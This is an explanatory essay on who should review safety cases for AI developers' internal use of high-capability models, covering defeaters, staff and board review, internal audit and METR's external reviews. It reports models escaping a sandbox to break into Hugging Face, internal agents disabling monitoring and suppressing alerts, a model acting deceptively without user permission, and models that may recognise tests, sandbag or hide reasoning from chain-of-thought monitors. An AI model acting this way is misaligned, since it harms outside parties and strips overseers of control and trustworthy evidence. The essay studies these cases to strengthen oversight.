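# Who should review safety cases for the internal use of high-capability AI models

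## What is a safety case for internal use, and what does reviewing it involve?

A safety case is an organised argument, with evidence behind each step, for believing that people can use a system safely enough for a stated purpose in a stated setting. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries, including aerospace and rail, later adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces their spread to criticism of an earlier approach, in which engineers in many of these industries showed safety by following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules did not push firms to examine the safety of the whole system.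 With a safety case, the developer must show that the system is safe, and readers treat it as unsafe until the argument persuades them.

AI developers and governments have borrowed the method for the most capable general-purpose models, so far with partial success. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post for the UK government's AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues concede that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for such a model, because the robust arguments it would need do not exist. Several developers instead publish risk reports, which are written assessments of the risks their models pose, and these are the closest thing to a safety case that a reviewer is likely to get.

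Internal use means a developer's use of its own model in its research, engineering and operations, whether or not the company releases the model. Many writers call it internal deployment, but they define it differently. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) limits the term to systems that only the developing organisation can use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also counts a released model when staff run it with extra capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. The wider definition seems better for review, because a model without its filters poses different risks from the product that customers buy.

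A high-capability model is one that has reached, or may have reached, a level at which the developer's safety framework (its own policy for managing severe risks) calls for stronger safeguards or a stronger justification. The definition includes models that may have reached that level because they need review about as much as models that clearly have. For example, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

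### Why internal use needs its own review

A company can use a model internally for weeks or months before outsiders hear of it. Delaney and colleagues put the period at six weeks or more for Mythos Preview. Anthropic opened an early version to its staff on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. The gap has probably shortened since then, though outsiders often cannot tell by how much. Some models never reach the public, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

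Anthropic set aside 24 hours for an alignment review (a check on whether a model acts against its developer's intentions) before widespread internal use of the model. The company had not done this before, and did so because it worried about damage to its own infrastructure. The system card, which is more than 240 pages long, followed six weeks later.

Inside the company, a model can also reach things that no customer's copy can. Delaney and colleagues list training infrastructure, safety-testing pipelines, security controls, proprietary code and model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model elsewhere. Staff may work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the usual safety filters.

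Many existing checks, such as outside testing, audits and public scrutiny, tend to begin only when a company releases a model. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's processes for assessing and reducing severe risks cover models it has deployed externally. They apply only "in some cases internally", where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. California and New York laws impose some duties on internal use, but these leave developers a good deal of discretion.

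In July 2026 OpenAI's models caused harm at this stage. During internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, the models escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company disclosed its own part on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. Reviewers who waited for release would never have examined this model, and neither would reviewers who thought of internal use only as staff asking a model for help with their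 code, because the harm came from a test.

### The parts of a case

Buhl, Hilton and colleagues break a safety case down into a precise claim about what "safe" means, some evidence, and an argument that links the two. Reviewers also work with defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 3,000 of its staff use a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software by itself, for three months. The claim is that the risk of the agent causing a serious security breach or slipping sabotage into the company's code is acceptably low for that period, those users and the permissions the agent has. The evidence comes from two sets of tests. In one, the agent had chances to misbehave and almost never took them. In the other, a monitoring system caught nearly all the bad actions that testers had planted. The argument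 is that the agent will seldom do harm because it rarely attempts harmful actions and the monitor catches nearly all of them, and that its limited permissions cap the damage from any the monitor misses.

The reviewer then reads the test logs and notices that the developer ran every test on an earlier version of the model than the one its staff are using. This mismatch is a defeater because it removes the reason for thinking the agent safe, even though it doesn't show that the agent is dangerous. Every result may be accurate and the conclusion still wrong, since further training could have changed how often the agent misbehaves or how well it hides its misbehavior. The developer can rerun the tests on the current version, produce evidence that the extra training made no relevant difference, or move its staff back to the version it tested.

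*Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting such doubts, gives a mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the claim as one example. It recommends a written rationale whenever someone dismisses a defeater, so that reviewers can check the reasoning. Such mismatches do occur. Anthropic ran most of the tests in the Mythos Preview system card on the final version of the model, but its staff had started with an early version. Anthropic (2026) also corrected a passage in its risk report on the same model three days after publication, to clarify that testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system rather than the full system.

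A safety case can hold even when some defeaters are unresolved. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case with a table of defeaters. One entry, marked "unresolved" and "high", is that an AI may act faster than its overseers can respond, even if it is poor at concealment. According to the accompanying text, an unresolved entry does not prove that the case will fail, because other safeguards may be sufficient. A reviewer has to judge whether they are.

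The coding-agent case lacks the simplest argument, that the model isn't capable of serious harm. Delaney and colleagues sort safety arguments by means, motive and opportunity, and expect arguments that the model lacks the means to cause harm to weaken first as models improve. For a high-capability model, these arguments are already weakening or soon will be. The reviewer therefore mostly assesses arguments about what the model is inclined to do and how well the safeguards would hold. Buhl, Sett and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers had no well-established methods for supporting such arguments.

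### Author, reviewer and decision-maker

The author writes the safety case, the reviewer tests whether it holds, and the decision-maker decides whether the use goes ahead. In the process that Buhl, Hilton and colleagues sketch, the reviewer either sends the case back to the author with comments or passes it on to the decision-maker, who then has the same choice.

One body sometimes does two of these jobs. A nuclear regulator, for instance, both reviews the operator's case and grants the licence. Authors reviewing their own work is more worrying, because someone who has spent weeks building an argument tends to read new evidence as support for it, and their employer may want the model in use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), in which Barrett and colleagues report on their review of a Google DeepMind safety case, gives confirmation bias and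 conflicted incentives as the reasons for external review.

In the coding agent example, the reviewer reports the version mismatch, the author repairs the case, and the decision-maker either suspends the agent in the meantime or lets staff keep using it. A reviewer who drafts the repair will end up judging their own work. The agent may also keep running even though the reviewer is right about the mismatch, if the reviewer has no influence over the decision, so the ability to judge a case and the power to stop a model should be considered separately.

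### The four questions

*Is the scope complete?* A reviewer has to know what the author is claiming before testing the claim. Buhl, Sett and colleagues expect the author to specify the system, the setting, how long the case remains valid and which changes call for a new one. Barrett and colleagues would also ask whether "the model" means the bare language model or the model with its tools, memory and guardrails. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" in the Google DeepMind case covered all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. For the coding agent, the reviewer might ask whether contractors have access and whether the author has addressed the risk from insiders as well as from the model. Delaney and colleagues want separate arguments for a model that misbehaves on its own initiative and for an employee who misuses it.

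Three months is also a long time for an internal model, because developers work through short-lived variants, and changes that look trivial one at a time can add up to a riskier system. Delaney and colleagues propose updating the case within 14 days whenever means, motive or opportunity has increased, or after a significant unforeseen incident. Feakins and colleagues think a safety case should cover a system from the start of development to its retirement. They also think AI researchers have concentrated too much on testing a finished model and too little on the design decisions that made it safe or unsafe.

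*Is the evidence true?* The reviewer needs to know whether the tests happened as the author describes, on the system the author names, and whether any unfavourable results were left out. Rerunning every test is rarely practical, so Buhl, Sett and colleagues suggest reproducing a selection. Even an accurate record of a test can mislead, because an AI model may recognise the test and behave better than usual, or deliberately underperform to hide what it can do (sandbagging).

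*Does the conclusion follow?* Barrett and colleagues recommend going through the entire argument and listing the defeaters at each step. This would reveal the version mismatch, as well as any evidence that is counted as two supports but is really one. The table in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* includes a defeater of this second kind, in which two separate claims rest on the same method of testing by proxy tasks. If the same people designed both sets of tests for the coding agent, both sets may omit any trick they didn't think of.

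*Is the residual risk acceptable?* Suppose the answers so far are all yes, and the author has shown that the chance of a serious breach over the three months is at most one in 10,000. (Probably no one can currently measure such a risk that precisely.) Someone must still decide whether to accept this remaining, or residual, risk. Facts such as the likely damage and the cost of another safeguard can inform the decision, but no test can determine how much risk is too much. The company gets most of the benefit of faster coding, while a breach can harm outsiders who never agreed to the risk, as happened to Hugging Face.

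The published thresholds involve a lot of choice. Buhl, Sett and colleagues suggest a limit of one in ten million per year for an event that kills 1,000 or more people, but only as an illustration. The worked case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* has a target of one in 10,000, and its table of defeaters records that the number has no derivation.

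How severe a harm must be to count is also undecided. Google DeepMind has written that severity "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" and is for society to determine. Society has not settled on a definition, so Barrett and colleagues chose one for their review: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Buhl, Sett and colleagues are concerned with catastrophic risks that start in the tens of thousands of deaths or the hundreds of billions of dollars. An accident that kills 500 people counts under the first definition but not the second, so the choice of definition could determine whether a safety case passes.

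Delaney and colleagues use a relative standard, under which internal use should add no meaningfully greater risk than publicly available AI systems and other tools already pose. This has the advantage that comparing risks is easier than measuring them absolutely. But the allowed risk grows whenever a company releases a more dangerous model. Whether that is tolerable is again a question of values, and expertise in machine learning gives a reviewer no special standing to answer it.

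### How far a review goes

A reviewer who works through all four questions is doing an adequacy review, which assesses whether the argument shows that the use is safe enough. A compliance review checks whether the developer followed its own policy, a standard or a law. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the two, and the coding agent example shows why this matters. Suppose the developer's policy requires tests before internal use. Because the developer ran tests, a compliance reviewer could correctly report that it followed its policy, even though the version mismatch remains.

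Compliance is still worth checking. Homewood and colleagues expect companies to follow their frameworks more closely when a review is coming, and reviewers can often check compliance from records. But following a framework makes a model safe only if the framework is sound, so Buhl, Sett and colleagues want a safety case to justify the framework itself, for instance by showing that models below its capability thresholds are safe enough to use.

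An adequacy reviewer can also check only the developer's argument or go beyond it. Checking only the argument takes less work and is enough to catch the version mismatch, but it is a poor way to find dangers that the developer never thought of. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers make their own analysis of how the model could cause harm and how much is at stake, and then compare it with the developer's. In one easily missed route to harm that they describe, a model in use today weakens the company's safety infrastructure, perhaps only because staff come to rely on it too much, and a later model does the damage. The coding-agent case could be right about all three months and still omit this route. An independent assessment takes longer, and the reviewer needs to know much more about how the company works.

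Four kinds of reviewer could do some or all of this work. The developer's safety staff know the model and its tests better than anyone, but they work for the company that wants to use it. The board of directors can overrule management but depends on it for much of its information. Independent experts, such as evaluation firms and academics, lack the author's attachment to the argument but need the developer to give them access. Government bodies, including testing institutes and regulators, have the best claim to decide on behalf of the people who would bear the risk, and a legislature can give them the power to stop a model's use.

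## How far can a developer's own staff and board review the case?

A developer's own staff nearly always review a case for internal use first, and often nobody else does. The value of their review depends on which staff do it and what happens when they object. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each described who decides, but they seem to have designed most of the steps for releases, and only some clearly apply to a model used only inside the company.

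### Who decides at each company

Anthropic's staff write a risk report. Earlier versions of the company's policy left the final decision on safeguards to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the executive in charge of carrying it out. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. This year's revisions also give a role to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and elect some of its directors.

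According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the board and the Trust must both approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger beyond what other developers are already creating. A second opinion is sensible here because a company in a race can make this argument about almost any model. In April 2026 Anthropic also authorised the Trust to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers, and formalised a requirement to brief the Trust regularly.

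These powers are narrower than a power to stop a model's use. If the board or the Trust refused to approve a report, that would presumably cause a delay, but only if the report relied on marginal risk. Management writes the report and so decides, at least at first, what it relies on.

The reports cover internal use to some extent, because Anthropic has to explain why it is continuing development as well as deployment. But in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays a charge by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that its separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

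Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes the company's wording at the time. When a model reached an alert threshold (a warning that it might be close to a dangerous capability), bodies "such as" the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council would approve the response plan. Under that wording, approval by any one of these councils would be enough, and perhaps approval by some other body would be too. The quoted sentence does not mention the board or internal use.

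OpenAI has more layers of review. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, and top leadership can approve or reject the recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions, and the board can reverse them where necessary. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommended removing leadership's ability to override the group. This would let the group make decisions instead of only advising, but the effect might be limited because its members are themselves OpenAI leaders.

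Whether these steps cover internal use depends on how capable the model is. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches the level it calls High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, the level above, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. This leaves a lot of internal use to OpenAI's discretion. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI determined only on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face by then.

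It's also unclear how long the framework will last. In May, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* that by August the company was describing the original version, written largely in December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

### What OpenAI added in September and November 2026

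On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) describes OpenAI's review process. Once the safety case is finished, a colleague other than its author looks for holes in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The Safety and Security Committee can see the case, and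 auditors get enough access to check its contents. If a problem emerges that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company must start a plan for pausing all affected runs. OpenAI was still putting these practices in place when it published them.

In theory, this arrangement is stronger than the advisory group, because a run needs every senior reviewer's agreement, whereas leadership can reject the group's advice. The dissent also helps because it makes someone responsible for finding flaws, such as tests that used the wrong version of a model, so nobody has to ask a busy colleague to do this as an awkward favour.

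In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz objects that only one level of management holds the vetoes. Ideally, he would give vetoes to the board and to technical staff as well. The small newsletter aidatumpoint reports, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, that OpenAI merged safety and research in 2026, so that the safety teams answer to a vice-president who answers to the chief research officer. If the report is right, Mowshowitz's objection is stronger, because the head of safety might have to veto a run that their own superiors want.

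The bigger limitation is that, according to OpenAI, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not the internal or external deployment of a model (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). Someone could therefore veto the training of a coding agent but have no veto under these guidelines over its later use by 3,000 employees.

OpenAI partly filled this gap on 18 November with the post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (when employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The move out of research deserves its own review because the argument for safety changes there, so a case that suits research could be inadequate for internal use. During research, OpenAI relies on isolated environments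 (sandboxes) and monitoring. As a model gains wider access, the company relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

The post is much vaguer about who checks the result. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee, which now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent. The safety review is compulsory, but "may" most naturally means that both the advisory group's part and the committee's oversight are optional. A team could also review a decision "with" the group and still make the decision itself.

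A company that changes its internal models every few days can't take every change to a senior committee, and most changes probably don't warrant it. But the company needs a rule for which cases to send up. It could send up any model that reaches a new capability level or gets wider permissions, and any case with an unresolved defeater. Without such a rule, the people who want to use the coding agent could notice the version mismatch and decide that it was minor, and the advisory group might never hear of it.

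| Developer | Step | Who takes it | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Write the risk report | Staff | Partly: it explains decisions on development as well as deployment |
| Anthropic | Check alignment before wide internal use | Staff, in 24 hours | Yes, but Anthropic first did this in 2026, for Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic | Decide on safeguards | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer (earlier versions) | As far as the report does |
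| Anthropic | Approve a report that relies on marginal risk | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | As far as the report does |
| Anthropic | Request outside review and approve the reviewers | Long-Term Benefit Trust | As far as the report does |
| Google DeepMind | Approve the response to an alert threshold | One or more internal councils (2025 wording) | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Recommend safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | At High, release only; at Critical, development too |
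| OpenAI | Approve or reject the recommendation | Leadership | Same |
| OpenAI | Oversee those decisions and, where necessary, reverse them | Safety and Security Committee oversees; the board can reverse | Same |
| OpenAI | Write a dissent; veto a training run | A colleague; any senior reviewer | No, training only |
| OpenAI | Review safety between stages | OpenAI; the advisory group and committee "may" take part | Yes |

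### When colleagues reviewed Anthropic's pilot report

The most useful public example of colleagues reviewing a document like this comes from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's deployed models would, on their own initiative, contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote it as practice for a document that Anthropic's policy might later require. They called it a risk report because it described the existing level of risk, and calling it a safety case might have implied that the risk had met some target.

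Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report looked mainly at Claude Opus 4 and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. It didn't think this was enough by itself, so it also analysed the most likely routes to harm individually.

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, who were not among the report's authors, wrote the internal review for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. They had access to evidence that the report does not present. They endorsed its assessment of the level of risk but doubted parts of its argument and evidence, and suggested improvements for future reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also reviewed the report and reached a broadly similar conclusion.

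Bowman and colleagues say that drafting the report and the two reviews led them to substantially revise their threat models (their accounts of how harm could come about). They say the process also supported changes to training that were intended to make a model's written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. They didn't accept every criticism, and thought that more time would have resolved some of the disagreements. Anthropic still published the report with both reviews, which is more useful to readers than a unanimous text that leaves out the disagreements.

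Colleagues can find real weaknesses in each other's work and publish them under their own names, but it is much less clear that they could stop their employer from using a model. The models were already in use and the verdict was favourable, so Ziegler and Hubinger never had to tell the company to give up a model it wanted. They also went through several rounds of revision with the authors, so by the end they were partly judging a report they had helped to shape.

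The exercise was also slow, because it put completeness ahead of speed. The report, published on 28 October 2025, described the risks as they stood that summer and included only a limited discussion of newer models. That is fine for a pilot, but if an internal model might be replaced within weeks, a review on that schedule would arrive after most of the risk had passed.

### What insiders have that others lack

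Insiders can look at almost anything. They can rerun a test, read the raw logs, or ask whoever built the monitor why it missed something. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, according to Bu, the company should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, evaluations and internal deployment. An employee with the test logs and deployment records for the coding agent could find the version mismatch in a few minutes. An outsider would first have to learn that the deployment records existed and then persuade someone to share them.

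A developer's own staff can also act quickly. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. For all the company's more capable models, the rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. OpenAI later extended it to every use of Astra with tools, which would include use by employees. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

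It is hard to imagine an outside body halting an agent that has set off an alarm. But halting an agent is much easier than deciding whether a 100-page argument holds. Staff can do it in minutes because they don't need to know what went wrong before they act. Reviewing the argument still takes days or weeks, even for people with full access, as Anthropic's pilot suggests.

Some evidence suggests that insiders can get a company to stop. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Its tighter security rules also caused significant costs and delays to research. In late September, the company scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal account quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its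 predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

These cases are encouraging, but neither is a hard test. The pause followed a public disaster. On GPT-6.1 Astra, safety and commercial interest supported the same decision, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described as normal because the model would not have been good for users. That decision was also about a release, and work inside the company could continue because OpenAI hoped to keep training from the same base model.

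A more convincing test of internal review would be a model that failed its safety review but was very useful to the company's own researchers. There appears to be no published case of a developer giving up such a model because its reviewers insisted, though outsiders might not hear about one.

### Why their judgment isn't enough

People who work on the same systems tend to rely on the same assumptions. Before July 2026, OpenAI relied on sandboxes to contain models under test, and in its November post the company says the Hugging Face incident showed why sandboxing alone isn't enough. A reviewer who started by assuming the sandbox would fail might have reached this conclusion earlier. An employee could have done this, but employees find it harder to doubt something that all their colleagues use every day.

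Access to the evidence is also less of an advantage if the model can interfere with it. In October OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An insider who relied on the monitoring would then see a clean record and could reasonably but wrongly conclude that nothing had happened. This is presumably one reason OpenAI wants tamper-proof logs.

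Staff reviewers may also have a financial conflict of interest. Employees of AI companies often own shares or hope to, and a stock market listing makes the value of those shares more immediate. Anthropic's *Announcements* page records the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and the launch of the roadshow for the company's public offering the next day. A reviewer who held shares and had doubts about the new models would have had to raise those doubts at a time when doing so could have cost them a lot of money. The dates are not evidence that anyone reviewed the models badly.

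Career incentives also matter, but their effects are harder to predict. Under the September guidelines, the senior leader in charge of a training run is directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews. That should make leaders more careful, but it might also make them reluctant to call something an incident. Mowshowitz would like any attempted misbehavior by a model to count as a misalignment incident, even if the safeguards block it. A rule like this would help because it leaves less to the judgment of people whose pay may depend on what counts as an incident.

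Pressure to launch cuts into the time for review. aidatumpoint quotes a memo from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, who wrote that demands on safety kept increasing because the company was training models at "a much faster cadence" and release cycles had shortened greatly. Management can also reorganise the reviewers. In August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The new groups may do the work equally well, but staff can't securely oppose management if it can dissolve their team.

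Insiders can still notice problems. Axios reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have been raising concerns that their most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely, and that some have questioned whether to train more capable ones before safety methods improve (relayed in Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*). The bigger difficulty is probably that a worried employee has no formal way to make the company act, which is an organisational problem and partly fixable.

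### Internal audit

One fix is an internal audit function, which banks and large listed companies commonly have. Internal auditors are employees who check whether the company's controls work as managers claim. They do not help run the controls, so they do not have to review their own work.

For the coding agent, an auditor would use the deployment records, rather than the safety case, to find out which version staff were using, and would compare it with the version in the test logs. The auditor could also check a sample of alerts to see whether someone had paused the agent in time, or look for test results in the logs that were missing from the case.

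How well internal auditors can review the case depends largely on whom they report to. If the head of audit reports to the executive in charge of research, that executive sets the audit team's budget, reads its findings first and influences the head's next promotion. Auditors who found a mistake by the research division, such as running tests on the wrong version of the model, would have to report it to the executive it embarrasses most.

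If the head of audit reports to a committee of the board, the committee approves the audit plan, receives the findings directly and decides whether to dismiss the head. Management may still handle tasks such as payroll. This arrangement makes the auditors more independent of the managers they are checking and gives directors information that doesn't come from those managers. The auditors are still not independent of the company, because they remain employees and may own shares.

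In its September guidelines, OpenAI promises auditors access to what they need. This is a good start, but access alone doesn't protect an auditor who finds something unwelcome, so the company would also need to decide whom auditors report to.

Auditors are generally better at compliance reviews than at adequacy reviews. They can establish that a test took place, on which model and with what result, but they would struggle to judge whether the model had recognised the test and behaved better because of it. A company could hire machine learning researchers as auditors, but it would probably recruit some of them from the teams under audit, and they would bring those teams' assumptions with them.

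### The board

Unlike these employees, the directors have legal authority over management. A board can order the company to stop using a model and can dismiss a chief executive who refuses. Developers have only gradually connected this power to their safety policies. METR compared three early policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and in all three the developers said only that they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

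However, directors serve part-time, usually alongside other jobs, and boards typically meet a few times a year. Employees could start using an internal model, come to depend on it and replace it between two meetings. Anthropic gave its staff 24 hours for the alignment review of Mythos Preview, and few boards could read the material in that time, let alone assess it. A board can more realistically decide in advance which findings must stop a model's use, and require management to bring it any request for an exception.

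The board would still depend on management to learn that such a finding existed. This problem was especially clear in 2024, when OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee made up of Altman, its chief executive, and three other directors. Altman was helping to oversee decisions for which he was responsible, and Fortune (2024) expected that his membership might attract scrutiny. He later left the committee, but doubts about the wider board have continued. Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by the New Yorker, reports that the board, which has the power to fire Altman, has filled up with his allies. An outsider can't easily verify this, and a director who is friendly with a chief executive may still vote against him.

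The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent because its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. Its regular briefings come from the company, so management can choose what the trustees see. Its right to request an outside review seems more valuable, since the review would give the trustees evidence that management hadn't selected. The trustees also contribute a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, where they could disagree with the company publicly.

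Directors also owe their duties mainly to the company. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This lets directors turn down profitable uses of a model, but it doesn't specify how to strike the balance, and the people who might suffer from a bad decision generally can't sue to enforce this duty. A board can properly accept a residual risk to its own company, but it has a much weaker claim to accept one on behalf of outsiders whose servers might be affected.

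OpenAI's committee is better placed to review the case, at least formally, because it belongs to the board of the nonprofit Foundation, whose directors serve a charitable mission. But the Foundation owns shares in the company, so it has more to spend on that mission when the company does well.

It is less clear what the committee can halt. Before OpenAI recapitalised in 2025, it negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions, including a promise that OpenAI would prioritise safety. That promise doesn't give the committee the power to stop a model. OpenAI's own framework goes further by letting the committee review management's decisions and letting the board reverse them or require a different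 course of action. The committee may therefore need the support of the rest of the board to halt anything.

It also matters whether any power to halt covers internal use or only releases. A committee that could block only releases would have had no opportunity to stop the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing models despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain them. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major lab has identified, and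 pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

These are allegations, and a court may reject them. If they are true, the Foundation's committee either didn't know what was happening in the company's test environments or knew and didn't stop it. It seems more likely that it didn't know, since it is a part-time committee that gets most of its information from management.

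## What do independent experts find when they review safety cases?

Very few outsiders have published a full review of a developer's safety case. When Barrett and colleagues published theirs in April 2026, the closest earlier work they knew of was METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR had Anthropic's help and saw confidential evidence, while Barrett and colleagues worked almost entirely from a published Google DeepMind paper. In May 2026, METR also published an assessment of internal use at four companies, which didn't start from any developer's argument.

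METR has reviewed three Anthropic documents. Each time, it agreed that the risk was low but found that some of the evidence or reasoning was weaker than Anthropic had made it look. The weaknesses probably matter more than the agreement, because Anthropic may later rely on similar reasoning to justify using much more capable models.

### An error that surfaced because METR asked

In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic went through nine ways Claude Opus 4 might contribute to a catastrophe, such as planting hidden flaws in code or corrupting the training data of future models. It also argued that the model was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work and couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on them.

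For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, sample data from alignment tests and the evidence behind an earlier decision that the model hadn't reached a capability threshold. METR also asked the company to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests. To check the company's answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. It completed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

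The checklist led to the most important finding. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer (their chain of thought), and researchers read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down incriminating thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out and still act on them. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic's staff could have checked this at any time, but it seems that nobody did until METR asked.

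METR still disagreed with Anthropic about what the model could hide. Anthropic's claim covered complex tasks, but keeping quiet about a goal may be a simple one. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never appeared in its chain of thought, and might recognise a test in the same way. That would make good results in Anthropic's alignment tests less reassuring. But METR thought this was unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

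METR calls an issue significant if it adds real uncertainty about a claim, and critical if it threatens the main conclusion. An earlier draft of the review had six significant and 17 minor issues. The published version has three significant and nine minor issues, mostly because Anthropic had revised its report or answered METR's questions. METR found no critical issues. Anthropic (2025) noted that no decision under its scaling policy depended on the report, so an unfavourable review would have had no formal effect.

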